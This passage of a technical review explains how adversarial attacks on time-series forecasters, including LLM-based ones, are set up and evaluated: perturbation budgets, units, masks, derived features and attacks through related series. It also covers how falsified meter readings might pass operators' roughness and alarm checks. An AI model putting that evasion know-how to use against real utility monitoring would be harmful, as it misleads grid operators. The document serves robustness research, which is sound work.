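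Dang-Nhu and colleagues enforce the budget without PGD, by minimising the size of δ plus a constant times the distance to the target and repeating the search with different constants until the perturbation is small enough. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* uses the same reparametrised gradient in a PGD loop with element-wise clipping. The loop starts from δ = 0, which works because the target, for example 100 times the original prediction, is far from the clean forecast.

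Sampling also makes it harder to choose the best iterate, because two runs on the same altered window give slightly different averages and a weaker δ can look strongest by chance. Using the same noise values at every step makes the iterates comparable, and drawing fresh samples at the end gives a fair estimate of the chosen perturbation's effect.

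## The budget: how large a change is allowed, and in what units

An evaluator has to choose the budget ε before running PGD, and the choice can decide the result. If ε is large enough, the attacker can replace the whole input window with readings from a different series, and any forecaster that responds to its inputs will fail. A tiny ε doesn't change any forecast noticeably. The number means little without its norm and unit, and forecasting papers differ on both.

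### What each norm permits on 96 readings

If an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 moves every reading in a window of 96 hourly readings by the full amount, in standardised units, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.1 × √96, or about 0.98. An ℓ2 budget of 0.98 therefore allows every change the ℓ∞ budget allows, as well as larger changes to fewer readings, such as 0.98 in one reading or 0.49 in each of four. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries in the change, so an ℓ0 budget of 5 lets the attacker change any five readings by any amount.

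Two simple forecasters show how much the norm matters. One predicts the average of the window, and the other repeats the last reading, a common baseline called persistence. The table gives the furthest an attacker can move each forecast.

| Budget | Window average | Last reading |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 of 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| ℓ0 of 5 readings | unlimited | unlimited |
| 5 readings, each by up to 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

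Under ℓ∞, the persistence and averaging forecasters are equally vulnerable. Under ℓ2, persistence is about ten times as vulnerable as averaging, because the attacker can apply the whole allowed change to the one reading that persistence uses. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore holds only for the norm used to measure robustness.

A fixed ℓ2 budget also allows less change per entry as the input grows. If the system records seven quantities instead of one, the window has 672 entries, and a budget of 0.98 spread evenly allows a change of only 0.038 per entry. Dividing the ℓ2 budget by the square root of the number of entries gives the root-mean-square change it allows per entry, which readers can compare across models with different inputs.

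A count of altered readings needs a limit on size beside it, since one reading of a million would wreck almost any forecast. Zhang and colleagues use such a hybrid limit. They argue that for time series both the number of altered steps and the size of each change matter, and that a single norm can't control both. Their attacker must satisfy

‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the window length and r is the share of steps that may change. With L = 96 and r = 0.25, the attacker can alter 24 readings by up to ε each. Setting r = 1 gives back the ordinary ℓ∞ budget.

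Projection onto the hybrid limit keeps the rL largest entries of δ, clips them to ±ε and sets the rest to zero. This works badly with signed steps, because after the first step from δ = 0 every entry with a non-zero gradient has the same size and the choice of the 24 largest is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing in advance which time steps to alter, by default the last ones in the window. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use an attack that selects a small subset of time steps as the data stream in.

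Ordinary norms also treat every time step alike, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ASAT*, consider wrong for time series. They argue that pixels are roughly interchangeable because a convolutional network responds to a pattern wherever it lies in the image, but that yesterday's reading and last week's are not. They give each input its own scale aᵢ between 0 and 1, so that an ℓ∞ budget of ε becomes a limit of aᵢε on input i. Recent readings get larger scales because they tend to matter more. Their aim was to train better predictors of trading volume. In a robustness test, the gradient already shows which readings matter to the model, so the limits should depend on what an attacker can change.

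### One series, five units

Every unit used in the literature is a rule for choosing bᵢ, the limit on the change to each reading, in |δᵢ| ≤ bᵢ. Heinrich and colleagues use a fraction of the standard deviation, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use a fraction of the range. Su and colleagues allow each reading to change by up to 10% of its own size. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) allows changes of up to 2% of the mean of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues state the limit as a multiple of the window's variance, with multiples from 0.25 to 1.

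A series has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 and runs from 50 to 150. Dividing it by ten has the same effect as recording it in a unit ten times larger.

| Rule | Limit, original series | In standard deviations | Limit, series divided by ten | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2% of the mean | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5% of the range | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
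| 10% of an average reading | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 × variance | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The limits on the original series differ by a factor of 50, although an abstract could describe any of them as a small perturbation. In a paper, "ε = 0.1" may mean 2 units or 10.

Only the variance rule allows a different number of standard deviations after the data are rescaled. Variance is in squared units, so a limit of ε times the variance equals εσ standard deviations, where σ is the numerical value of the standard deviation in the data's unit. If the rule allows 5 standard deviations for a series in megawatts, it allows 5,000 after the same series is converted to kilowatts.

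The May 2025 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues sets the budget as ε* = ε · var(x), with the stated aim of keeping it consistent across series of different scales. Multiplying by the standard deviation would achieve that, but multiplying by the variance does not. It is unclear whether this affects the published experiments. If the code first standardises each window, the variance is 1, the two rules give the same result, and the budgets run from 0.25 to 1 standard deviation. The paper does not describe such a step. A figure caption describes the attack as acting on "raw inputs", which could mean they were not standardised, but the paper also uses "raw" for the unattacked forecast, so the phrase may only mean unaltered inputs.

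The step size suggests that the data was standardised. Each PGD run made 300 steps of 0.05, which can move a reading by at most 15, so on the example series the attack could never use more than 15% of its limit of 100. "Var" may also be a slip for the standard deviation. The paper gives no link to code, and Zhang and colleagues revised it in December 2025, so anyone who wants to compare these budgets with others should first ask the researchers which rule the code applies.

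The other units have weaknesses too. The standard deviation includes predictable variation. A smooth daily cycle that swings 28 units either side of its mean has a standard deviation of about 20, even with no noise. The range depends only on the highest and lowest readings, so one faulty spike in the training data can double the budget.

A budget set as a percentage of the mean works poorly for a series that stays close to a large constant value. The frequency of a European power grid, for example, stays near 50 Hz with a standard deviation of, say, 0.02 Hz. A budget of 2% of the mean would allow changes of 1 Hz, or 50 standard deviations, and a real deviation of that size would be an emergency.

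The size of a percentage budget also depends on where the temperature scale puts zero. Ten per cent of 20 °C is 2 °C. The same temperature is 68 °F, and 10% of that is 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. In kelvin, 10% would allow a change of 29 degrees. This matters for the ETT data that Su and colleagues attack, which include temperatures from electricity transformers.

### Zeros, physical limits and whole numbers

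If the budget is a percentage of each reading, the attacker can't change a reading of zero. With a 10% budget, an attacker can change a solar farm's noon output of 40 MW by up to 4 MW but can't change its night readings, which make up roughly half the window. This is defensible for solar power, because output at 3 a.m. is physically impossible and a simple check would catch it. It makes much less sense for a wind farm on a calm day or a shop on a day with no sales, because the true value could easily have been above zero and an intruder can write 4 as easily as 0.

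The problem gets worse if someone applies the rule after standardising. An average reading of 100 becomes 0 and can't change. A reading of 140 becomes 2 and can move by 0.2, which is 4 of the original units, whereas 10% of the original reading would allow 14. Su and colleagues define their limit on the raw series. Forecasting code often standardises the data as it loads them, so an evaluator who adopts the rule has to check whether the attack receives raw or standardised values.

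Su and colleagues limit the change pₜ to a reading vₜ by |pₜ| ≤ ε|vₜ|, but their printed update multiplies the sign of the gradient by vₜ instead of |vₜ|. When a reading is negative, this moves the input in the direction that lowers the error. The mistake has no effect on electricity consumption, which is never negative, but it would weaken the attack on standardised data, where about half the values are below zero. Using |vₜ| in the update as well as the limit corrects this.

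A limit in standard deviations has the opposite fault, because it can allow impossible values. With a limit of 2 units, an attacker can turn a consumption of 1 into −1. The remedy is to clip twice, once to the budget and once to the physical range, so that for a quantity between 0 and a capacity C,

max(−ε, −xᵢ) ≤ δᵢ ≤ min(ε, C − xᵢ).

In standardised units, the lower limit has to be the standardised value of a zero reading, which is −100/20 = −5 for the example series. Clipping standardised inputs at 0 would rule out every reading below the average.

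Some data, such as the daily births and sales in Zhang and colleagues' datasets, come in whole numbers. If the attack works on continuous values and the evaluator never rounds them, the result describes inputs that the real system could not receive. Rounding to whole numbers removes any change smaller than half a unit, so on a series with few sales per day, an ℓ∞ budget below 0.5 items has no effect. Similarly, if a meter reports to the nearest tenth of a megawatt, rounding removes any change smaller than 0.05 megawatts.

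### Models that rescale each window

Per-window normalisation makes some changes in the forecast unavoidable. With ReVIN, adding a constant to every reading shifts the forecast by the same amount, and rescaling every reading rescales the forecast by the same factor. If every reading rises by 10%, the window's mean and standard deviation also rise by 10%, so the network receives the same normalised window and the forecast rises by 10%.

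All six pretrained models in Zhang and colleagues' study scale the window. Four use ReVIN, Chronos divides by the window's mean, and TabPFN-TS subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In each case, raising every value in the window by 10% leaves the scaled input unchanged. Under the percentage rule used by Su and colleagues, an attacker can therefore shift the forecast of any of the six models, including the two on which PGD does not run, by 10% without gradients or queries.

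As a baseline, an evaluator can test these uniform shifts by adding ε to every reading in one run and subtracting it in another, then keeping the forecast with the larger error. For a ReVIN model, neither shift can raise the mean absolute error by more than ε. If PGD raises the error no further than the shifts do, the model has merely followed the level of its inputs. The error could still do harm, because a utility that plans for 10% too much demand wastes money whatever the cause, but a better model would not prevent it.

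With normalisation, "one standard deviation" can also mean that of the training data or that of the window. Suppose the example series has a quiet week with a standard deviation of only 4 units instead of 20. A budget of 0.1 training-set standard deviations is still 2 units, but the model divides by the window's standard deviation of 4, so the network receives a change of 0.5.

The effect is very large in an almost flat window. If the readings vary by 0.2 and the attacker adds 2 and subtracts 2 in alternate hours, the window's standard deviation jumps to about 2. The layer then multiplies the network's output by a factor ten times larger, so the forecast may swing much more widely around its average even if the network's own output hardly changes. A budget tied to the window's standard deviation prevents this because it shrinks when the readings vary less, but it then lets the attacker change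 almost nothing in quiet periods. An intruder has no such limit, so a security test should state the budget in the original units and report quiet windows separately.

### Where the number should come from

Most papers take over ε from earlier work or choose a round number. There are better grounds, and each supports a different claim.

The limit can be based on sensor accuracy. If a meter is accurate to 1%, a reading of 100 could mean a true value anywhere from 99 to 101, so a limit of 1 unit, or 0.05 standard deviations, keeps the altered data within what the meter could have reported. A large forecast error under this limit shows that the model is fragile to measurement errors that happen to form a harmful pattern. The limit does not apply to an intruder who controls the data link, since they can send any number. Real sensor errors rarely follow the gradient, although a badly calibrated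 meter that always reads 1% high produces something close to the uniform shift.

An evaluator can keep ε below the unpredictable variation in the readings. The spread at the same hour on similar days is one way to estimate that variation. Random noise of the same size is a useful comparison for the attack. Liu and colleagues made this comparison for an attack that uses only the models' outputs. One target was LLMTime, which gives the past readings to a language model as text and takes its continuation as the forecast. With GPT-4 on hourly data from electricity transformers, random noise raised the mean squared error by 7%, from 0.071 to 0.076, and the attack raised it by 17%, to 0.083.

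For another method, Time-LLM, noise increased the squared error slightly more than the attack did (0.102 against 0.099, from a clean 0.089), although the attack increased the mean absolute error more. A result like this suggests either that the attack is weak or that the budget is so large that any disturbance that size does harm. For a fair comparison, the noise needs the same root-mean-square size as the perturbation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε meets this condition when the attack uses its full limit everywhere, though about a third of the noisy readings will then move by more than ε.

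The budget can be compared with the model's clean error, which is its error on unaltered inputs. If a forecaster is typically wrong by 1.75 MW and the budget is 2 MW, a uniform shift alone can more than double the error of a ReVIN model. The reported rise in error would then be large for any model that follows its inputs. A budget well below the clean error gives a more informative test, because a large rise then means that the model magnifies small changes. Clean error also affects detection, because an operator who compares each new reading with yesterday's forecast of it expects misses of about 1.75 MW and is unlikely to notice a change of 0.5 MW.

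*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) defines the budget by the alarm threshold of a monitor. It assumes a detector that scores each incoming reading, for instance by its distance from earlier forecasts of the same reading, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable, and the attacker may make any change that does not trigger more alarms than usual. Anand and Pappas consider this more realistic than a norm bound because, they argue, real attackers are limited by detection and not by an arbitrary cap on size.

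Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 units, and the monitor checks one reading an hour. An alarm set at 15 units would go off falsely about 24 times a year. Raising the threshold to 20 units would cut false alarms to about one every two years, but the attacker's budget would grow by 5 units. ε then depends on an operating decision that someone at the utility can explain.

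Detection-based budgets are not necessarily tighter than norm bounds. The monitor compares new readings with forecasts, and the forecasts depend on earlier readings that the attacker may already have altered, so if the readings drift slowly, the forecasts can drift with them. Anand and Pappas point out that for some models the permitted attacks can exceed any finite norm bound. Their attacker also knows the detector and its threshold, which is a sensible worst case but uncommon in practice, and the result applies only to that detector. If nobody monitors the feed, an intruder has no reason to stay within 0.1 standard deviations, and only the physical range of the data limits the attack.

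### Imperceptible to whom?

Many papers justify a small ε by calling the change imperceptible. Liu and colleagues describe their 2% perturbations this way, and Su and colleagues call their 10% limit a condition of "magnitude imperceptibility". *Fre-CW* similarly argues that the attack must limit the size of perturbations directly because larger ones would be easy to detect. The criterion comes from image recognition, where its meaning is clear. A person looking at the altered photograph still sees the same object, and so judges the classifier's new answer to be wrong.

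Smart meter readings usually reach a forecasting model without a person looking at them. An engineer might look at a plot, but whether a change is visible depends on the scale of the axis. A change of 2 units is invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 150 and obvious on one that runs from 95 to 105. The observer is more often a program, which can compute quantities that a person would not see in a plot.

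Suppose a series follows a smooth daily cycle with a standard deviation of 20, and an attack moves each hourly reading up or down by 2 units, a tenth of a standard deviation, in an irregular pattern. A monitor could measure roughness with the second difference, xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁, which is small wherever the series bends gently. Its typical size is 1.4 units on the clean series and 5.1 after the attack, so a few lines of code would detect the change, though most people would miss it on a plot.

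If the series also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, the typical second difference is 12.3 before the attack and 13.3 after it, a rise of 8% that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation over one window. The same ε is much easier to notice in the series without noise, so a threshold in standard deviations can't guarantee that a change goes unnoticed. Adding 2 units to every reading doesn't change the second difference, so it would pass the roughness test, but it might fail another test, such as comparing the feeder meters' total with the substation's own reading.

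Su and colleagues identify another check, one that isn't possible with separate photographs. Consecutive lookback windows share most of their readings, so an attack that treats each window separately assigns conflicting values to the same hour. Anyone who keeps the earlier window can compare the two and see past readings change every hour, however small each change is.

A claim that an attack is imperceptible is easier to defend if it specifies which checks the altered readings pass. For example, another researcher can test the claim that "the altered readings stay within 2 MW of the originals and pass the operator's range and roughness tests at the usual false-alarm rate". Su and colleagues allow changes of up to 10% of each reading, which is half a standard deviation for an average reading in the example series. Changes that large could well fail such tests on smooth data.

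Zhang and colleagues write of minimal perturbations but warn that excessive distortion leads to unrealistic inputs. If their largest budget is one standard deviation, an attacker could move every reading in a sine-shaped daily cycle by more than a third of the distance from trough to peak.

### Reporting a curve

No single ε suits every reader's system, so an evaluator should report the error at several budgets, starting with ε = 0. For example, two forecasters might have errors that grow linearly with the budget, as the worst-case absolute error of a linear model does. Model A has a clean error of 3 units, which rises by 2.5 for each unit of ε. Model B has a clean error of 4, which rises by 1.

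| ε (units) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Testing only at ε = 0.5 would favor A, and testing only at ε = 2 would favor B. The lines cross at about 0.67 units, so the better choice depends on whether an attacker could plausibly change the readings by more than that. The lines also show how large a change each model can take while staying within a given error limit. If the operator can tolerate an error of 5 units, the largest change is ε = 0.8 for A and ε = 1 for B.

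Zhang and colleagues plot such curves of absolute error and also give tables that average over all sixteen combinations of r and ε. The average is convenient for ranking models, but it weights the largest budgets as heavily as the smallest and hides any crossing of the curves. With the hybrid limit, plotting a separate curve for each r distinguishes the effect of r from that of ε.

The horizontal axis should show the budget in original units as well as standardised ones, with marks at the sensor's accuracy and the model's clean error. Adding curves for random noise of the same size and for the uniform shift shows how much of the rise in error comes from the attack's search for a bad direction. Roughly logarithmic spacing, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, covers most budgets in use with few extra runs. When the budget comes from a monitor, the axis can show the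 false-alarm rate instead of ε, so the operator can see how much accuracy each additional false alarm per year would protect.

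## Which inputs the attack may change

A budget limits how much each input can change, but the evaluator also has to decide which inputs can change at all. Papers often describe an attack as perturbing "only the inputs", which can mean that it leaves the true future values alone, or that it changes only some columns of the input table, only some time steps, or only some series. A study can get one of these right and another wrong, so each needs its own check.

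### Leaving the true future alone

The attack must not change the true values, or labels, because the evaluator scores the forecast against them. The update rule never changes them, but the code around it can, because all the test windows are slices of one stored series. With a lookback of 96 hours and a horizon of 24, a reading is first a label in 24 windows and then an input in the next 96, so code that perturbs an input in the stored series also changes a label in other windows.

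NumPy and similar array libraries usually return a slice of a series as a view, which shares memory with the original. If the attack code adds δ to that slice in place, it overwrites the stored series. Later windows that overlap the slice then contain the altered readings, including as labels.

If the code attacks the windows in time order and scores each one immediately, the labels stay unchanged, because no earlier window has used them as inputs. If the loader shuffles the windows, or the code attacks the whole test set before scoring any of it, the labels change too. In either case, the total change to a reading can exceed the budget ε, because each new attack treats the already altered reading as the original and may move it by another ε. After 96 windows, a reading can be 96ε from its true value.

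This example shows how altered labels affect the score. A persistence forecaster, which repeats the last reading, is run on five hourly readings of 50, 52, 55, 53 and 54 MW. Its errors for hours 2 to 5 are −2, −3, +2 and −1 MW, so its MAE is 2 MW. The attack budget is 1 MW.

| Attack | MAE against the original readings | MAE against the overwritten series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lower every reading by 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
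| Move each input in its worst direction | 3.00 | 3.25 |

If a bug lets the attack overwrite the labels as well as the inputs, lowering every reading lowers the forecasts and the labels together, which completely hides the attack's effect. When neighbouring readings move in opposite directions, the same bug exaggerates the damage. Correcting the reported figure requires rerunning the attack.

A real intruder can cause the same contamination at a utility. If the utility scores yesterday's forecasts against falsified meter readings, its monitoring will show the figures in the right-hand column. Its costs depend on real demand, so they follow the middle column. After the uniform shift, the monitoring would show no change.

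The evaluator can catch the bug by computing the clean error before and after the attack, since the two must agree to the last digit. Scoring in the wrong units is a related mistake. Some code divides both the forecast and the label by the standard deviation of the input window, so an attack that raises the standard deviation of a quiet window from 0.2 to 2 makes every error look ten times smaller. Scoring in the original units, against a stored copy of the original readings, avoids both problems.

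### Open and closed columns

Each row of the input table usually holds several quantities. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) uses records taken every minute for four years in one household. The column to predict is total active power. The others are reactive power, voltage, current and three sub-meter readings, which cover the kitchen, the laundry room, and the water heater and air conditioner. Other forecasting models also receive weather forecasts and calendar features.

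These columns come from different places, so an attacker who can write to one often can't write to the others.

| Column | Source of the values | What altering it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Past values of the target | the main meter | access to that meter or its data link |
| Measured covariates | other sensors | access to those sensors |
| Weather forecasts | an outside provider | interference with the provider's feed |
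| Calendar features | the system clock | access to the forecasting system itself |

The code must handle weather forecasts carefully because they are legitimate inputs but cover the hours to be predicted, so they sit in the same rows as the labels. In the wind-farm study by Heinrich and colleagues, for example, falsifying a wind-speed forecast doesn't change the wind, so the true output remains a fair standard for scoring.

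The attack should normally leave calendar features unchanged. Many systems encode the hour as the sine and cosine of its angle on a 24-hour clock, so 6 a.m. is (1, 0). An attack with a budget of 0.1 could turn this into (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any hour of the day. PGD will change these columns if the evaluator allows it, because the gradient doesn't account for what the numbers mean. An evaluator who worries about a tampered clock can test the other 23 hours one by one.

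### The masked update

A mask M is a table of the same shape as the input, with a 1 for every entry that the attack may change and a 0 for every entry it may not. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, g for the gradient and u for random values between −ε and +ε, the attack becomes

start: δ ← M ⊙ u

each step: δ ← clip(δ + α · M ⊙ sign(g), −ε, +ε).

The mask has to appear in both lines. Suppose the code omits it at the start and the random value for a closed input is 0.07. The masked steps never change that value. In the linear forecaster used earlier, with weights (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), an error of 0.07 in the first reading shifts the forecast by 0.042, even though the attacker isn't supposed to be able to change that input.

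Another shortcut is to run ordinary PGD and set the closed entries to zero at the end. This respects the mask but can produce a weak attack. Suppose the clean forecast is again 0.55 and the attacker's target is 0.59, with a budget of 0.1, a step size of 0.04 and a start at δ = 0. Only the second and third readings are open.

- Without a mask, the first step gives δ = (0.04, 0.04, −0.04) and a forecast of exactly 0.59. The loss is zero and the attack stops. Deleting the first entry then leaves a forecast of 0.566.
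- With the mask at every step, the attack continues to δ = (0, 0.10, −0.10), and the forecast reaches 0.59.

The search without a mask relied on a change that the code later discarded, so it never used the rest of its perturbation budget on the readings it was allowed to change.

For an ℓ2 budget, the code must also apply the mask before dividing the gradient by its length. Here the full gradient has length 0.678, but the part for the inputs the attack may change has length only 0.316, so dividing by the full length would make every step less than half as long as intended.

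The mask must apply to the raw readings, not to the rescaled window inside the model. If a forecaster subtracts the window's mean and the attack raises 24 of 96 readings by ε, the mean rises by ε/4. The attack therefore also lowers the other 72 values that reach the network by ε/4. Masking the rescaled window would hold those 72 values fixed and produce a window whose mean isn't zero, which the scaling layer can never output.

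Many programs store the budget as an array instead of a single number, so the evaluator can give each column its own limit, such as 0.5 metres per second for wind speed and 2 MW for past output. Setting an entry to zero keeps the attack from changing that input, because clipping removes any change to it, so the program doesn't need a separate mask.

### Columns that constrain each other

An attack that may change some columns but not others can create physically impossible records. In the household data, active power can't exceed voltage times current. At 240 V and 4.5 A, the limit is 1.08 kW. If the attack raises the recorded power by 10%, from 1.0 kW to 1.1 kW, the power exceeds that limit, and a one-line check detects the error.

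The sub-meter readings set a lower limit on the total load. A load of 1.0 kW uses about 16.7 watt-hours in a minute. If the sub-meters together recorded 16 watt-hours in that minute, the total can't have been below 0.96 kW. An attacker who controls only the main meter therefore has much less room to lower the reading than to raise it. The evaluator can add such limits to the clipping step, along with the physical range.

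Data preparation also makes the attacker's changes differ from the changes in the model's inputs. Krishan and colleagues average the minute readings into daily values before training. To raise one daily average by 0.1 kW, an intruder has to add 0.1 kW all day, or 2.4 kW for an hour, roughly the load of an electric kettle. A tiny change to the daily input can therefore require an obvious change at the meter. Krishan and colleagues also fill each missing reading with the mean of its column, so someone who blocks readings can replace real values with the average, a change that no limit of ε describes.

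### Features computed from other inputs

Many forecasting systems compute extra inputs from the readings, such as a *lag feature*, which repeats an earlier value, or a *rolling mean*, the average of the last few values. When an attack changes one reading, every feature computed from that reading has to change with it. Otherwise the model receives inputs that no series of readings could produce.

Suppose the last three hourly readings were 52, 55 and 53 MW, and the model forecasts

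1.2 × latest reading + 0.3 × previous reading − 0.5 × three-hour mean.

The attacker may change each reading by up to 2 MW. If the code treats the three features as separate inputs, the attack raises the first two by 2 MW and lowers the mean by 2 MW.

| | Latest | Previous | Three-hour mean | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53 | 55 | 53.33 | 53.43 |
| Features changed separately | 55 | 57 | 51.33 | 57.43 |
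| Readings changed, features recomputed | 55 | 57 | 54.00 | 56.10 |

The middle row is impossible under the budget. The oldest of the last three readings would have to be 42 for them to average 51.33, since the other two are 55 and 57, and 42 is 10 MW below its real value. The best attack within the budget changes the readings to 50, 57 and 55 and raises the forecast by 2.67 MW. Treating features as independent inputs gives an increase of 4 MW, which overstates the effect by half.

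The fix is to perturb the readings and include the feature calculation in the function under attack. If φ computes the features, the forecast is f(φ(x + δ)), and backpropagation differentiates through φ. The latest reading affects the forecast through its own weight and a third of the mean's weight, so its sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.5/3 = 1.03. The sensitivity is 0.13 for the previous reading and −0.17 for the oldest. The absolute values of all three sum to 1.33, and multiplying by the budget of 2 gives the 2.67 MW in the table.

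The same altered reading is used in later forecasts. In hourly data, the latest reading becomes the previous one an hour later and remains in the three-hour mean for the next two hours. If the model uses a 24-hour lag, the reading appears again a day later. Some features also use readings from before the lookback window. A weekly mean uses 168 readings, although the model may receive only 96 of them directly. The perturbation should therefore cover every raw reading used to compute any feature.

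PGD can miss attacks that work through features whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. One example is a count of the hours with demand above 60 MW. A tiny change in a reading usually leaves the count the same, but moving a reading from 59.9 to 60.1 MW raises it by one. For models with such features, the evaluator should add a search that tries readings just across the threshold.

### Which time steps matter most

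An attacker may control the meter for only part of the window. The mask then limits the attack to those rows, and the result depends on which rows they are. In a linear model, the best five readings to change are those with the five largest absolute weights. In a neural network, the absolute gradient at each input gives the same kind of ranking, but only for small changes around the current input.

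Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to pretrained forecasters with a window of 128 readings. For each window, they computed the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to every reading and marked the 25 readings with the largest gradients. They then counted how often each position was marked across datasets. Positions close to the start of the forecast were marked most consistently, so Zhang and colleagues let their attacks change the last part of the window by default.

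The result is plausible, since the latest reading is usually the best single guide to the next one. However, the count shows where the largest gradients were but not how much larger they were than the rest. Zhang and colleagues also combined datasets with different sampling intervals, and a position 96 steps back is one day ago in 15-minute data but four days ago in hourly data. A peak in sensitivity to the reading from the same time yesterday would spread over several positions and could disappear from the combined chart.

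The model Moirai was highly sensitive at particular input positions across datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because it divides the input window into blocks of readings. Letting the attack change only the last readings could then understate Moirai's vulnerability, because the attack couldn't change some of its most sensitive inputs. A fairer comparison between models would also let the attacker choose the positions with the largest gradients in each model.

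The attack can also choose which time steps to change by masking them instead of using gradients. Su and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that first perturbs the whole window, then scores each time step by masking it, and keeps the changes only at the most important steps. The remaining readings return to their true values. The surviving changes can be poorly adjusted, as with any mask applied at the end. The evaluator can correct this by keeping the chosen positions and running masked PGD on them again.

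The number of readings the attack may change matters as well as their position. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened the window from 128 to 512 readings and let PGD alter half of them, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold. Su and colleagues found the opposite for SegRNN, a recurrent model they trained on the transformer data. Its error under every attack they tested fell as the window grew from 48 to 120 readings.

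The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether a longer input window makes a model easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained models and perturbed each window separately, while Su and colleagues trained a model for one dataset and required the perturbations to agree across windows. Su and colleagues also measured the error under attack, which can fall with a longer window simply because the clean forecast improves. A fixed share of a longer window also contains more readings that the attack may change, 256 instead of 64 in the first experiment. Keeping that number constant while lengthening the window would isolate the effect of the extra history.

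### Attacking one series through the others

Some forecasters predict many related series together and use the past of each one to forecast the others. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* includes an early test of whether an attacker can exploit these links. The attacker may alter the past of up to κ series, but not the past of the target series being forecast.

The main model was DeepVAR, a recurrent network that outputs a probability distribution over ten series at once. It received 96 hourly readings of each series and predicted the next 24 hours. In the electricity experiment, each series was one customer's consumption, and the attack targeted one customer's forecast for the last of the 24 hours. The goal was to change that forecast to half or double its value without the attack, and the researchers reported whichever target produced the larger error.

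Finding the exact best κ series to alter is impractical for large problems, so the researchers used two approximations. The deterministic version runs PGD on all the series, adds up the absolute changes in each one, and keeps only the changes to the κ series with the largest totals. It sets all other changes to zero, including any change to the target. The probabilistic version learns a distribution over perturbations in which each series has some chance of staying untouched. The expected number of altered series is at most κ, although a single draw can alter more.

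The table gives the weighted quantile loss, which scores probabilistic forecasts by penalising predicted quantiles that are too high or too low and dividing by the size of the true values. A lower loss is better.

| Limit κ on altered series | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, probabilistic | Traffic, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 |
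| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 | 0.362 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 |

On the electricity data, the deterministic attack raised the loss by 20% when it altered one other customer's data and doubled it when it altered five customers' data. The probabilistic attack more than tripled the loss with five. The traffic data record the occupancy of road lanes in San Francisco, and the attack targeted two of those lanes. Only eight other lanes were available, so the last row for traffic shows the result of altering all eight.

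On the traffic data, altering one or three series made the forecast slightly better. This may be partly because the published algorithm lets PGD change the target series during the search and deletes those changes afterwards. The search can therefore depend on a series that the attacker can't change, as in the example with the late mask. Keeping the target series fixed from the first step would give a fairer test of the indirect attack.

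The budget was also very large. Each reading could change by up to half of the largest past value, whereas Su and colleagues allow 10% of each reading. As written, the formula takes that maximum over all ten series, so every series gets the same limit. If one customer peaks at 1,000 kW and another at 20 kW, the attacker can add 500 kW to either. A change that large would fail a basic range check on the smaller customer's data.

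Small differences between the figures deserve little weight. The deterministic result for one altered customer has a mean loss of 0.341 with a reported spread of 0.21, much larger than the rise of 0.056 over the clean loss. A separate experiment with apparently the same settings gave 0.390. In that experiment, a perturbation built on a single-series model raised the loss only from 0.288 to 0.322. The attacker seems to need a model of how the series affect one another, though this result covers only one target in one dataset.

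The results for a second forecaster, Informer, are clearer because it outputs single values and the reported spreads are small. On the traffic data, its MSE was 0.055 both without an attack and with one altered series. It rose to 0.106 with three altered series and to 1.314 with all eight, about 24 times the clean error. When the forecast covered 168 hours instead of 24, the error started at 0.359 and reached 1.214. Even with this large perturbation budget, the attack had to alter several series to increase this model's error substantially.

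An attack that alters one series to change the forecast of another works only if the model mixes the series. PatchTST, for example, processes each series separately, so the gradient of one series' forecast with respect to another series' past is zero. A utility that fears tampering with a neighbour's meter could prevent this indirect attack by using such a model, if it accepts some loss of accuracy.

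### One altered value per timestamp

Running PGD separately on each window can assign up to 96 different false values to the same meter reading, but an intruder who alters the meter's record can store only one of them.

A linear forecaster with a three-hour window shows why an attack may change the same reading differently in different windows. Let its weights be 0.6 for the latest reading, 0.3 for the one before and −0.1 for the oldest. One reading appears in three successive windows, first as the latest, then as the middle one, then as the oldest. Suppose the clean residuals in these windows are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, and the attack budget is 0.1.

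| Position of the reading | Weight | Residual | Gradient of squared error | Best change for this window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.60 | +0.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.1 |
| Oldest | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.02 | −0.1 |

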